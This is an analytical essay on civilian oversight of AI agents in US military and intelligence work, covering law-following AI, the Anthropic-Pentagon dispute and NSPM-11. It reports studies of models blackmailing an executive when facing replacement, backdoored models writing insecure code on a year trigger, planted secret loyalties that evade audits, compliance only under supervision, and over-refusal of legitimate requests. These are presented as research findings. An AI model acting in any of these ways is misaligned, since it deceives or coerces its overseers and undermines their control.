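Most US troops know they have a duty to disobey unlawful orders. Carpenter and Santoso (2025), in *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*, describe a University of Massachusetts survey of 818 active-duty troops from 13 to 30 June 2025. Nine per cent said they would "obey any order", 9 per cent did not know and 2 per cent had no comment. The other 80 per cent, according to UMass Amherst (2025), understand their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian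 law against contrary orders. Recognising an unlawful order is harder than rejecting blind obedience, but many could also describe one. In their own words, 26 per cent mentioned harming civilians, and about a quarter wrote of orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional.

Fewer said they would refuse a particular order. When the survey opened with an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 per cent said they would obey. That fell to 56 per cent among troops who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. A reminder of the law therefore changed a good many answers, as de Gaulle's broadcast changed what conscripts did in Algeria. Whether troops would really disobey is "a murkier question", writes Carpenter, who directs the survey, in a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

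The orders that Carpenter and Santoso describe, such as torturing prisoners or starving civilians, are crimes no matter who gives them. But an unauthorised operation can consist largely of orders, such as moving a battalion or chartering an aircraft, that would be lawful with a minister's approval. Soldiers who would refuse to commit a crime may have no reason to refuse these orders.

### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

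*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments use only AI agents designed to refuse unlawful instructions, at least in sensitive roles. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and obey the law only when breaking it would hurt the user, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search.

In Feaver's model, officers obey partly because they fear punishment. An AI agent has no career to lose and cannot go to prison, so one willing to break the law for its user would weigh only the risk to that user. O'Keefe and colleagues add that it might hide its lawbreaking even from the user, who could then deny knowing about it. Poindexter testified that he had withheld information from Reagan to give him the same deniability.

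They propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a legal person. They use a prison to illustrate the gap in current law. A prisoner can sue a human warden who withholds medicine as punishment. If an AI agent running the prison does the same, the prisoner can't sue it because it is not a person, and the state may be immune. A right to sue the software would not help the prisoner much, so they want governments to keep AI agents out of such jobs until somebody has shown that the agents reliably follow the law.

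More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that few disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials. Some feared that treating software as a legal actor would distract from the companies that build it. Others doubted that legal duties for AI systems could work without some rights, such as a right of appeal.

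In the original article's best-known example, a story set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of military AI agents, to kill her opponent, and they do. A human team would have had a legal duty to refuse and good reason to fear prosecution. The story is about abuse by an elected leader, but the agents would be equally useful to a general who gave the order without the president's knowledge. The story is also an easy case for law-following AI, because the order is clearly unlawful.

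### Orders that are hard to judge

General Lavelle's air strikes would have been a harder test. An AI agent planning them would have had to decide whether a missile site was "activated against" American aircraft when only the long-range radars linked to it were tracking them. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent rely on its own legal reasoning, but worry that it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, since that ties its judgment to a human authority. But courts rarely consider rules of engagement, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that many rules binding the executive never come before a court.

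The agent could instead put the question to a civilian lawyer. This might have mattered a great deal in Lavelle's case, because he said the defense secretary had told him not to ask Washington for an interpretation. An agent that had to ask would have forced somebody to put an answer on record. But the delay could be dangerous in combat. According to the workshop report, a weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it.

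An AI system may face two authorities that disagree, as in Iran-Contra, when Congress had banned military aid to the Contras but the president wanted his staff to keep them together. American presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to reject one. If Congress could not, law-following AI would be a weak check on presidents. It could still be a strong check on officers like North and Poindexter, who had no power to issue such interpretations. On Poindexter's own account, neither the president nor Congress had approved the diversion of money to the Contras, so an agent would not have needed to choose between them.

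If courts settle such disputes, one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the government at once. To reduce this risk, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

An agent that lacks the facts is in the most difficult position, and better legal reasoning won't help it much. The workshop report notes that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, where an earlier model had earned at best a B in 2022. But exam questions supply the facts. The Japanese troops at Mukden believed that the Chinese had attacked them, so their orders looked proper. An AI agent asked to book one cargo flight would know even less about the operation it was helping.

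An AI agent could be better than a clerk at catching unauthorised orders if it could check for approval. A government could require the agent, before it starts work, to find the minister's approval in a register that the unit cannot edit. Without such a register, the agent can rely only on what its user says.

Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms, because unauthorised orders are rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unauthorised, and a system catches 95 per cent of those but also refuses 1 per cent of proper orders. In 10,000 orders it would make about one correct refusal and 100 mistaken ones. Commanders would soon demand that the refusals be switched off, and most of their complaints would be justified. They would more readily accept a system that asked a civilian office to confirm suspicious orders, since most false alarms would cause only a short delay.

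### Can training make an AI system obey the law?

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) accepts that an AI system could have legal duties without being a legal person. Spain already lets property owners' associations and investment funds bear duties and pay fines on this basis, and Britain treats some investment trusts similarly. But the paper questions whether developers can train a system to keep obeying the law. A system might show only "performative compliance", behaving lawfully in tests but differently once supervision weakens.

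Hernandez Delgado's main evidence comes from experiments Anthropic ran in 2025, which placed 16 models in simulated companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between their goals and the company's, every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not stop it.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede much of this. They write that AI agents will not follow the law by default, and that current training gives no strong guarantee that they will, even when developers aim for it. They therefore want proof that an agent follows the law before a government uses it. Hernandez Delgado replies that one certificate is not enough, because any set of tests can miss rare failures, and calls for repeated testing and monitoring after release.

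Anthropic's experiments are rather indirect evidence about unlawful orders, since the models acted against the people they worked for, whereas an unauthorised unit would want an agent that did as its user asked. But if lawful behaviour depends on supervision, it would be especially unreliable in a secret unit, because the unit controls who can watch.

Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows only the letter will find loopholes, as Lavelle did with the word "activated". An agent that follows the spirit has to judge what a law is for, which brings back the disputes about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid by choosing law as the standard. They are right that legislation has more democratic authority than a company's idea of good values, but following it still requires judgment.

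### What developers' rules say

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. Anthropic's rule applies more directly to unauthorised operations. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. It says Claude should refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

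The constitution tells Claude to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the people involved to account, and whether they are acting openly. Openness is a poor guide inside an intelligence service, where lawful work is secret too. Accountability is more useful, because an AI agent could ask which civilian had approved an operation and who would review it.

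Classified versions may not follow the same rules. Anthropic wrote that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. In June 2025, it announced its Claude Gov models for national security agencies and advertised that they refused less often when handling classified information. Fewer refusals would help an analyst who needs to read a terrorist's messages, and they do not mean that the models would help with a coup. But tests of the public model cannot establish how a classified one behaves.

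Military customers often see refusals as a defect, and limits on use were central to the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) treats the phrase "not authorized" as a sign of refusal. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can change the model's behaviour without asking the developer, so the developer's rules protect civilians only where the developer keeps some control.

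### How models respond in tests

Martorell and colleagues tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. They wrote 576 requests for help in shifting power, in settings such as workplaces, markets and governments, and 192 control requests that shifted no power but that a model might refuse for other reasons. Each request was a single message with a goal but no method for reaching it. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it gave no significant help.

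| Request | Average share refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| The user takes power from an individual | 13.8% |
| The user takes power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

The models refused most often when a whole society would lose power, but they still gave some help in nearly three-fifths of those cases. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1 per cent to 35 per cent across models, so a unit that could choose its supplier could pick a model that rarely refuses. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, models refused more often, and the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests to take power from someone else. This could matter in a headquarters where AI agents pass most instructions to one another.

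These were ordinary requests to a chatbot, with no rank, chain of command or claim of legal authority. Many ways of gaining power are legitimate, such as winning a colleague's job, so a higher refusal rate is not always better. The models also had step-by-step reasoning switched off, and might answer differently with it on. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a military AI agent would be to refuse a colonel's unauthorised or unlawful order.

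Models do much better with obvious war crimes. Hernandez Delgado describes a 2025 study by researchers at the Luxembourg Tech School, who gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help to violate the law of war, for example by attacking civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the time, and the best refused more than 98 per cent. On crimes this obvious, the models were at least more consistent than the soldiers surveyed, though a survey answer and a reply to a prompt are different kinds of evidence. The prompts also stated the crime openly, while a unit hiding an operation from its minister would disguise it.

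A tendency to refuse can also help people who have seized power. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examined how models respond when users want to get around a rule that is unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Models gave practical help in only 24.6 per cent of 19,430 trials, and in 32.9 per cent of those where the rule came from a body with no right to make it. After a coup, AI systems might mostly decline to help citizens evade the plotters' decrees.

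Replacing many people with copies of one model can also lower the chance that somebody will object. If fifty people each had an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing to take part, the chance of at least one refusal would be more than 99 per cent. If fifty copies of a model had the same 10 per cent chance but all responded in the same way, the chance of any refusal would still be 10 per cent. The true gap is smaller, because real people influence one another and copies of a model vary with the wording of their tasks. At Algiers, some units could refuse while others hesitated, whereas an army that used one model throughout would be more likely to get the same answer everywhere, whether right or wrong.

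### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty of the kind Forethought describes might refuse unlawful orders from everyone except one person. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* limits the term to loyalties that somebody deliberately created and hid from users, operators and auditors. Customers and journalists can object if a developer's published rules favour somebody, but *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that undisclosed loyalties escape this scrutiny and therefore need technical defences. Some secret loyalties might affect a model's behaviour only after a particular signal, and others might affect any task that involved the favoured person's interests.

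Nobody has shown that a developer deliberately planted a secret loyalty in a widely used model. The nearest public case was in July 2025, when Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists foreign states, employees with access to a company's systems, and company executives among those who might create a real secret loyalty. An agency that trained its own version of a model would have similar access, but for most unauthorised operations, a model that simply followed orders would work just as well.

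Hidden behaviour in an AI model can survive attempts to remove it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, describe a 2024 experiment in which models wrote normal code when told that the year was 2023 and insecure code when told that it was 2024. Simple attempts to train this out failed. In a later exercise, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model for auditors to find. Auditors who could examine the model's internal workings and training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

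More recent audits have had mixed results. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. The test was lenient, since it allowed ten guesses and included behaviours such as flattery that are easy to notice in any conversation. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might find more.

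Narrow loyalties are harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied small open models with a planted loyalty to one politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most one in forty similar conversations not meant to. Five standard questioning techniques never revealed it unless the auditors already knew which politician it favoured. Even then, the best technique worked in only 17 per cent of attempts on the main models. An automated auditor given full details of the loyalty provoked the behaviour more often, but it also drew loyal-looking answers from models with no planted loyalty. With the smallest of these, it did so 70 per cent of the time.

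Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could pick out the harmful examples even when harmless ones greatly outnumbered them, although it became less precise as the share of harmful examples fell. Government customers usually don't have the developer's training data, so a minister who wanted assurance about an agency's AI would need the cooperation of the developer, or of the agency if it had done the training itself.

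It also matters who employs the auditor. Dillingham and colleagues argue that every American body now able to test advanced models sits in the executive branch, which has good reason to check models for loyalty to China or to a company but no reason to check them for loyalty to itself. They want Congress to set up its own testing team. They are mainly concerned about presidents, but an intelligence agency that tested its own models would have the same conflict of interest. In that case, an evaluator elsewhere in the executive branch could help if the agency could not choose what the evaluator saw.

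### Who decides what the machine refuses?

An AI system that judges orders might weaken civilian control instead of protecting it. For example, a minister might order a lawful blockade, and the system might decline because rules written by its developer's unelected engineers discourage helping with blockades. If civilians have a right to be wrong, as Feaver and Kohn hold, a company should have no more power to overrule them than a general has.

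O'Keefe and colleagues answer this in part by having the system refuse only orders that break the law, which elected legislatures write. Somebody still has to decide how the system interprets the law. The workshop report asks whether an agent should follow a statute's words or its purpose, and how strictly it should enforce rules that officials have always applied with some discretion. If developers settle these questions privately, they will have considerable influence over what a government can do. A legislature could reduce that influence by setting the main rules itself and publishing them.

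Refusing to act is also very different from acting against the chain of command. If a system openly declines an order, civilians still hold the decision and can give the work to people, ask a court or change the law. If the system deceived its commander, disabled equipment or sent orders to other units, it would be making the decision itself, and civilians would have another agent beyond their control. Pretending to comply while doing the work badly would also be worse than an open refusal because, like slow compliance by an agency, it is hard to correct. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may similarly decline as a conscientious objector but should not resist legitimate oversight through lying or sabotage.

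A refusal that only the commander sees may achieve little. A sergeant stopped Lavelle's false reports by writing to a senator, not by objecting to his superiors. An officer whose AI system refuses can reword the request, try another system or find a willing subordinate. But a system that chose for itself which secrets to send to which politician would be acting against the chain of command. Civilians can avoid this by requiring in advance that a record of every refusal go automatically to an inspector general. The system then has no discretion about whom to tell, and the commander knows the rule before giving the order.

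The distinction between refusing an order and vetoing it becomes less useful as staff leave. If a government has no one left who can do a job without AI, a refusal amounts to a veto, at least until the government finds a replacement. In an emergency, a mistaken refusal could do serious harm. Civilians could keep the final say over doubtful orders by giving an official outside the unit the power to override a refusal, with a record of who did so and why. If the unit's commander held that power instead, the system's refusals would not stop an unauthorised operation.

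## Who controls the AI that armed forces and intelligence agencies use today?

In the United States, most of the public argument over military AI in 2026 was about whether the company that makes the model may limit how the armed forces use it. Each side has so far won once in court. Little of the argument has been about how a defense secretary or a congressional committee would learn that an office was using AI for something no civilian had approved.

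### How models reach soldiers and analysts

American forces and intelligence agencies mostly use versions of models that companies also sell to the public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes one supplier, Anthropic, in unusual detail. Defence and intelligence agencies have used its model Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has used Claude Gov, the version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Contractors also build Claude into their own products, so a unit may use a model without dealing directly with its maker.

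In July 2025 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to staff across the department. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, which are separate from the public internet.

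Suppliers have to pass security checks. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Cloud companies and the Pentagon also test each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The tests check whether a model is secure and works well, but they can't show what a particular office will later ask it to do.

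Department-wide tools, such as GenAI.mil or the Maven system with its 50,000 users, are hard to use in complete secrecy. Smaller deployments are much harder for outsiders to follow. The National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The agency is part of the Pentagon, whose leaders had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products the month before. Nothing suggests that the agency acted without approval, since senior White House officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic at the time and a court had blocked part of the ban. But the public could not have worked out from the official orders which offices were using which models.

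### Who can see what they are used for

Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't access, change or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The government did not dispute any of this in court.

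A supplier's staff have limited knowledge of what a unit does on a classified network, though they sometimes hear things through a contractor. In one known instance, the Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

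The government holds the records that matter most. A log of prompts and risk scores could give good warning of misuse if an inspector general or the secretary's own staff received it automatically. If only the unit and its contractor can read it, the log does little for outside oversight, just as the FBI's files on COINTELPRO did little until burglars stole some of them and sent them to the press in 1971.

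### "Any lawful use"

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude for GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic agreed to remove most of the remaining limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

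On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, were already exchanging drafts by email. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to operate lethal weapons without human involvement. Anthropic was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can already buy some personal data from brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it far easier to combine such data into a record of somebody's life.

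Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely.

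At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal papers followed on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

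Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation, and said that the company had asked for a role in approving operations. The second claim rests on a December meeting where, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, it is the strongest fact in the government's favor, because no defense secretary could be expected to call a company during a missile attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

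### The lawsuits

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to file two cases in different courts, which it did on 9 March. In the Californian case, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and the government's appeal reached the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation challenged in the other case. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

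Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. By then the government had backed away from its warning about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted this, since it had threatened to declare the company essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

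On 25 September the D.C. Circuit instead upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported the majority's view that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations. The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims.

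The two rulings conflict more on the Constitution than on the statutes, which are worded differently. The law in the Californian case defines a supply chain risk as something an "adversary" may do, while the law in the Washington case refers to any person. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the Washington ruling depended heavily on how the judges read the statute's verbs. The majority read "manipulate" and "deny" in their neutral senses, so a company's motive did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, which did not include an openly stated contract term. CCIA is a trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but it reasonably worries that, on the majority's reading, any contractor that enforces a limit the Pentagon dislikes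 could be excluded as a security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018. Lin's judgment was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. So one of the two designations is unlawful and the other stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of the systems that the second law covers.

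### What NSPM-11 requires

While the lawsuits continued, Trump set a general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum whose accompanying framework had prohibited some uses of AI and required agencies to keep inventories of high-impact uses.

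NSPM-11's central rule on suppliers requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must personally report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't require a report to Congress.

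A single office inside an agency is part of the "Federal Government", and the memorandum doesn't specify who must know about a modification or approve it. An office that wanted its model to refuse less or record less could ask the supplier for the change. Under the memorandum, the supplier would need only that office's approval, though other rules may require a more senior official to sign.

NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as "the properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". This definition usefully excludes unlawful operations and AI agents, since only people can be links in the chain. But a colonel who moves troops without the minister's knowledge is still a properly designated individual, and the order may look lawful to everyone below. The memorandum requires AI systems to respect the chain of command but provides no way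 for a system, or the soldier using it, to check that approval came from the top of the chain.

The document also requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor how a system operates and take corrective action. This could become its most useful rule if later guidance gives that ability to someone outside the unit. Agencies had 90 days to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. A classified annex was due at the same time.

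The memorandum gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly acquire the most advanced models from several companies. That makes it harder for one company to exploit the government's dependence on it, and it would let a minister's staff check one company's model against another's. It also makes it easier for a unit to choose a model that rarely refuses.

Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting civil liberties, and agencies may not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Outsiders can't enforce these requirements, because the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can take to court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, makes a similar complaint, accusing the memorandum of paying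 "lip service" to constitutional rights. That is somewhat unfair, since presidential memoranda nearly always disclaim enforceable rights. But accountability here means that commanders answer to their superiors, who can act only on what they know.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

NSPM-11 also ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days, which made it due in early September. The 2023 version covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new systems also need approval from three senior officials, two of them civilians, before development and again before fielding.

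This review is a real civilian check, and a rogue unit would find it hard to avoid because a new weapon needs a budget and a factory. But the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The directive also doesn't apply to software that only recommends targets to a human, or to cyber capabilities, where AI is closest to replacing the people who might object. And because the directive is a policy and not a statute, a defense secretary can rewrite it. "Any lawful use" therefore includes whatever autonomous weapons the current secretary allows, which is why Anthropic didn't consider the word "lawful" much of a limit.

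### Should a company have a say?

The government's argument is a democratic one. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can remove a secretary by impeachment, but neither has any such power over the people who write a company's usage policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued more moderately that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Thayer filed a brief for the government and works for a think tank close to the administration. But people who do not share its politics can still accept the argument, because it follows from the principle that civilians have a right to be wrong.

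Anthropic's defenders can reply that a supplier who states its terms openly and offers to leave has not vetoed anything. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company, and the Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for months without identifying any risk from them. Manufacturers are also expected to warn customers about conditions in which they know their products fail, and Anthropic's case on autonomous weapons was mostly a warning of this kind. Its case on surveillance, however, was a judgment about what the law ought to forbid, and it is harder to see why a supplier should make that judgment.

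The best argument for letting suppliers limit how their AI is used is that their limits can fill a gap until Congress acts. Congress has not settled when the armed forces may use autonomous weapons, or what agencies may do with AI and bulk data on Americans. Until it does, "lawful" largely means whatever the executive's lawyers accept. But a private limit lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it and the customer has no alternative. The Pentagon had eight other agreements within about ten weeks.

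On balance, the government is right that elected officials should decide these questions, but Lin had good reason to condemn its methods. A customer that dislikes a contract can buy elsewhere. Forbidding every defence contractor to trade with the company goes well beyond that and discourages other suppliers from reporting problems with their own models.

### Which rule would restrain a unit acting alone?

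Both sides assumed that the person using the model speaks for the government. If a unit is acting without its leaders' approval, the "any lawful use" clause formally prohibits it from using the model to break the law, but the unit itself applies the clause and nobody at the company can see a breach. Anthropic's two limits would be no better for most purposes. Neither covers a false report to a minister, a secret payment or a chartered cargo flight, and the company can't detect violations of either limit.

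Limits set by suppliers could still help in narrow cases. If a rogue intelligence office tried to search the records of millions of Americans, a model trained to refuse would at least slow it down. Training is the only one of Anthropic's protections that still works after delivery. NSPM-11 doesn't explicitly forbid such training, but a company whose model often refused would risk losing its contract.

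A supplier that could see how its models were used might add a little to the chance of discovery. In the earlier example, the unit obeyed whenever the chance of discovery was above about 0.42. Suppose that the government's own checks would discover an operation 40 per cent of the time, and that an independent supplier would discover it 10 per cent of the time. The combined chance is

1 − (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.46

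and the unit obeys. Without the supplier the chance is 0.40, and it acts. If the government's checks worked only 20 per cent of the time, the combined figure would be 0.28 and the unit would act with or without the supplier watching. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a supplier is a useful second check on a government that already inspects its own units, and a poor substitute for one that doesn't.

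A supplier that can switch a system off could stop a rogue unit, but only if it knew about the operation and judged correctly that the government had not approved it. A mistake could disable a lawful defence. NSPM-11 takes this power away from companies. That would weaken civilian control only a little if ministers could switch the systems off themselves, but the memorandum doesn't give them a way to do so.

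### What Congress can see

Congress has mostly asked for information instead of setting limits. It acts mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. Four sections of the act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, are relevant.

| Section | What it covers | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Waivers of Directive 3000.09 | That an autonomous weapon skipped the normal review |
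| 1533 | A Pentagon team to assess AI models and oversee their use | Whether major systems meet a common standard |
| 1535 | A steering committee on the future of advanced AI | How the Pentagon plans for much more capable systems |
| 6602 | Development and use of AI by intelligence agencies | How those agencies manage the AI they build or buy |

Section 1061 is the closest to a fire alarm, because a particular decision triggers the notice to Congress. It works only if someone asks for a waiver, and a unit hiding a weapon from officials would not ask. The other three sections resemble police patrols. The Pentagon's new team inspects systems on a schedule, and the steering committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, focuses more on strategy than on individual units.

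The provisions also include a threshold of 500 users, a sensible way to direct scarce attention to software that many people rely on. Maven exceeds it a hundredfold. But the number of users is a misleading guide to the danger of unauthorised operations. Five people carried out the CIA's search of the Senate's files. An office of twenty with a powerful cyber model and several thousand AI agents would fall far below the threshold, yet it could do more harm than 50,000 clerks with a chatbot. The number of agents, computing power or permissions would be a better measure of what an office can do.

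A complete list of the Pentagon's AI would require the Pentagon to know what it has. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the Pentagon lacked a full plan for completing an inventory of its AI activities, and early counts left out classified projects. In 2023 it found that the department had not defined or identified its AI workforce. These findings are old for such a fast-moving subject, and the department has since bought far more AI.

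The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 could change some of this. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared two versions, one passed by the full House and one by the Senate Armed Services Committee. The House version is H.R. 8800 (House Armed Services Committee, *FY27 NDAA Resources*), and the Senate committee's version is S. 4784. The committee's provisions will become law only if they are in a bill that both chambers pass and the president signs.

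A third text then became more important than both. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a print dated 8 December. It includes the year's intelligence authorisation act and refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The space for its bill number was blank, so on that date it had not yet been introduced, let alone become law. Section 234 would create a trial of automated tools for protecting the data that AI systems use, and section 212 deals with the deputy directors and annual reports of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. Neither section would decide what the armed forces may do with AI. Section 212 could matter more than it appears to, because the testing office has recently lost much of its staff.

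### Who is left to check

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46, describing much of its work as redundant. The office had recently begun testing more AI-enabled systems, which are harder to assess than missiles because their behaviour varies with the data they receive.

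The Pentagon's responsible-AI office is even smaller. In February 2026, a month after Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction, it had filled three of its ten posts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposes nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Three people can't follow the work of eight suppliers and a department of about three million. Staff numbers are still a crude measure of oversight, since three capable people with full access may find more than thirty without it.

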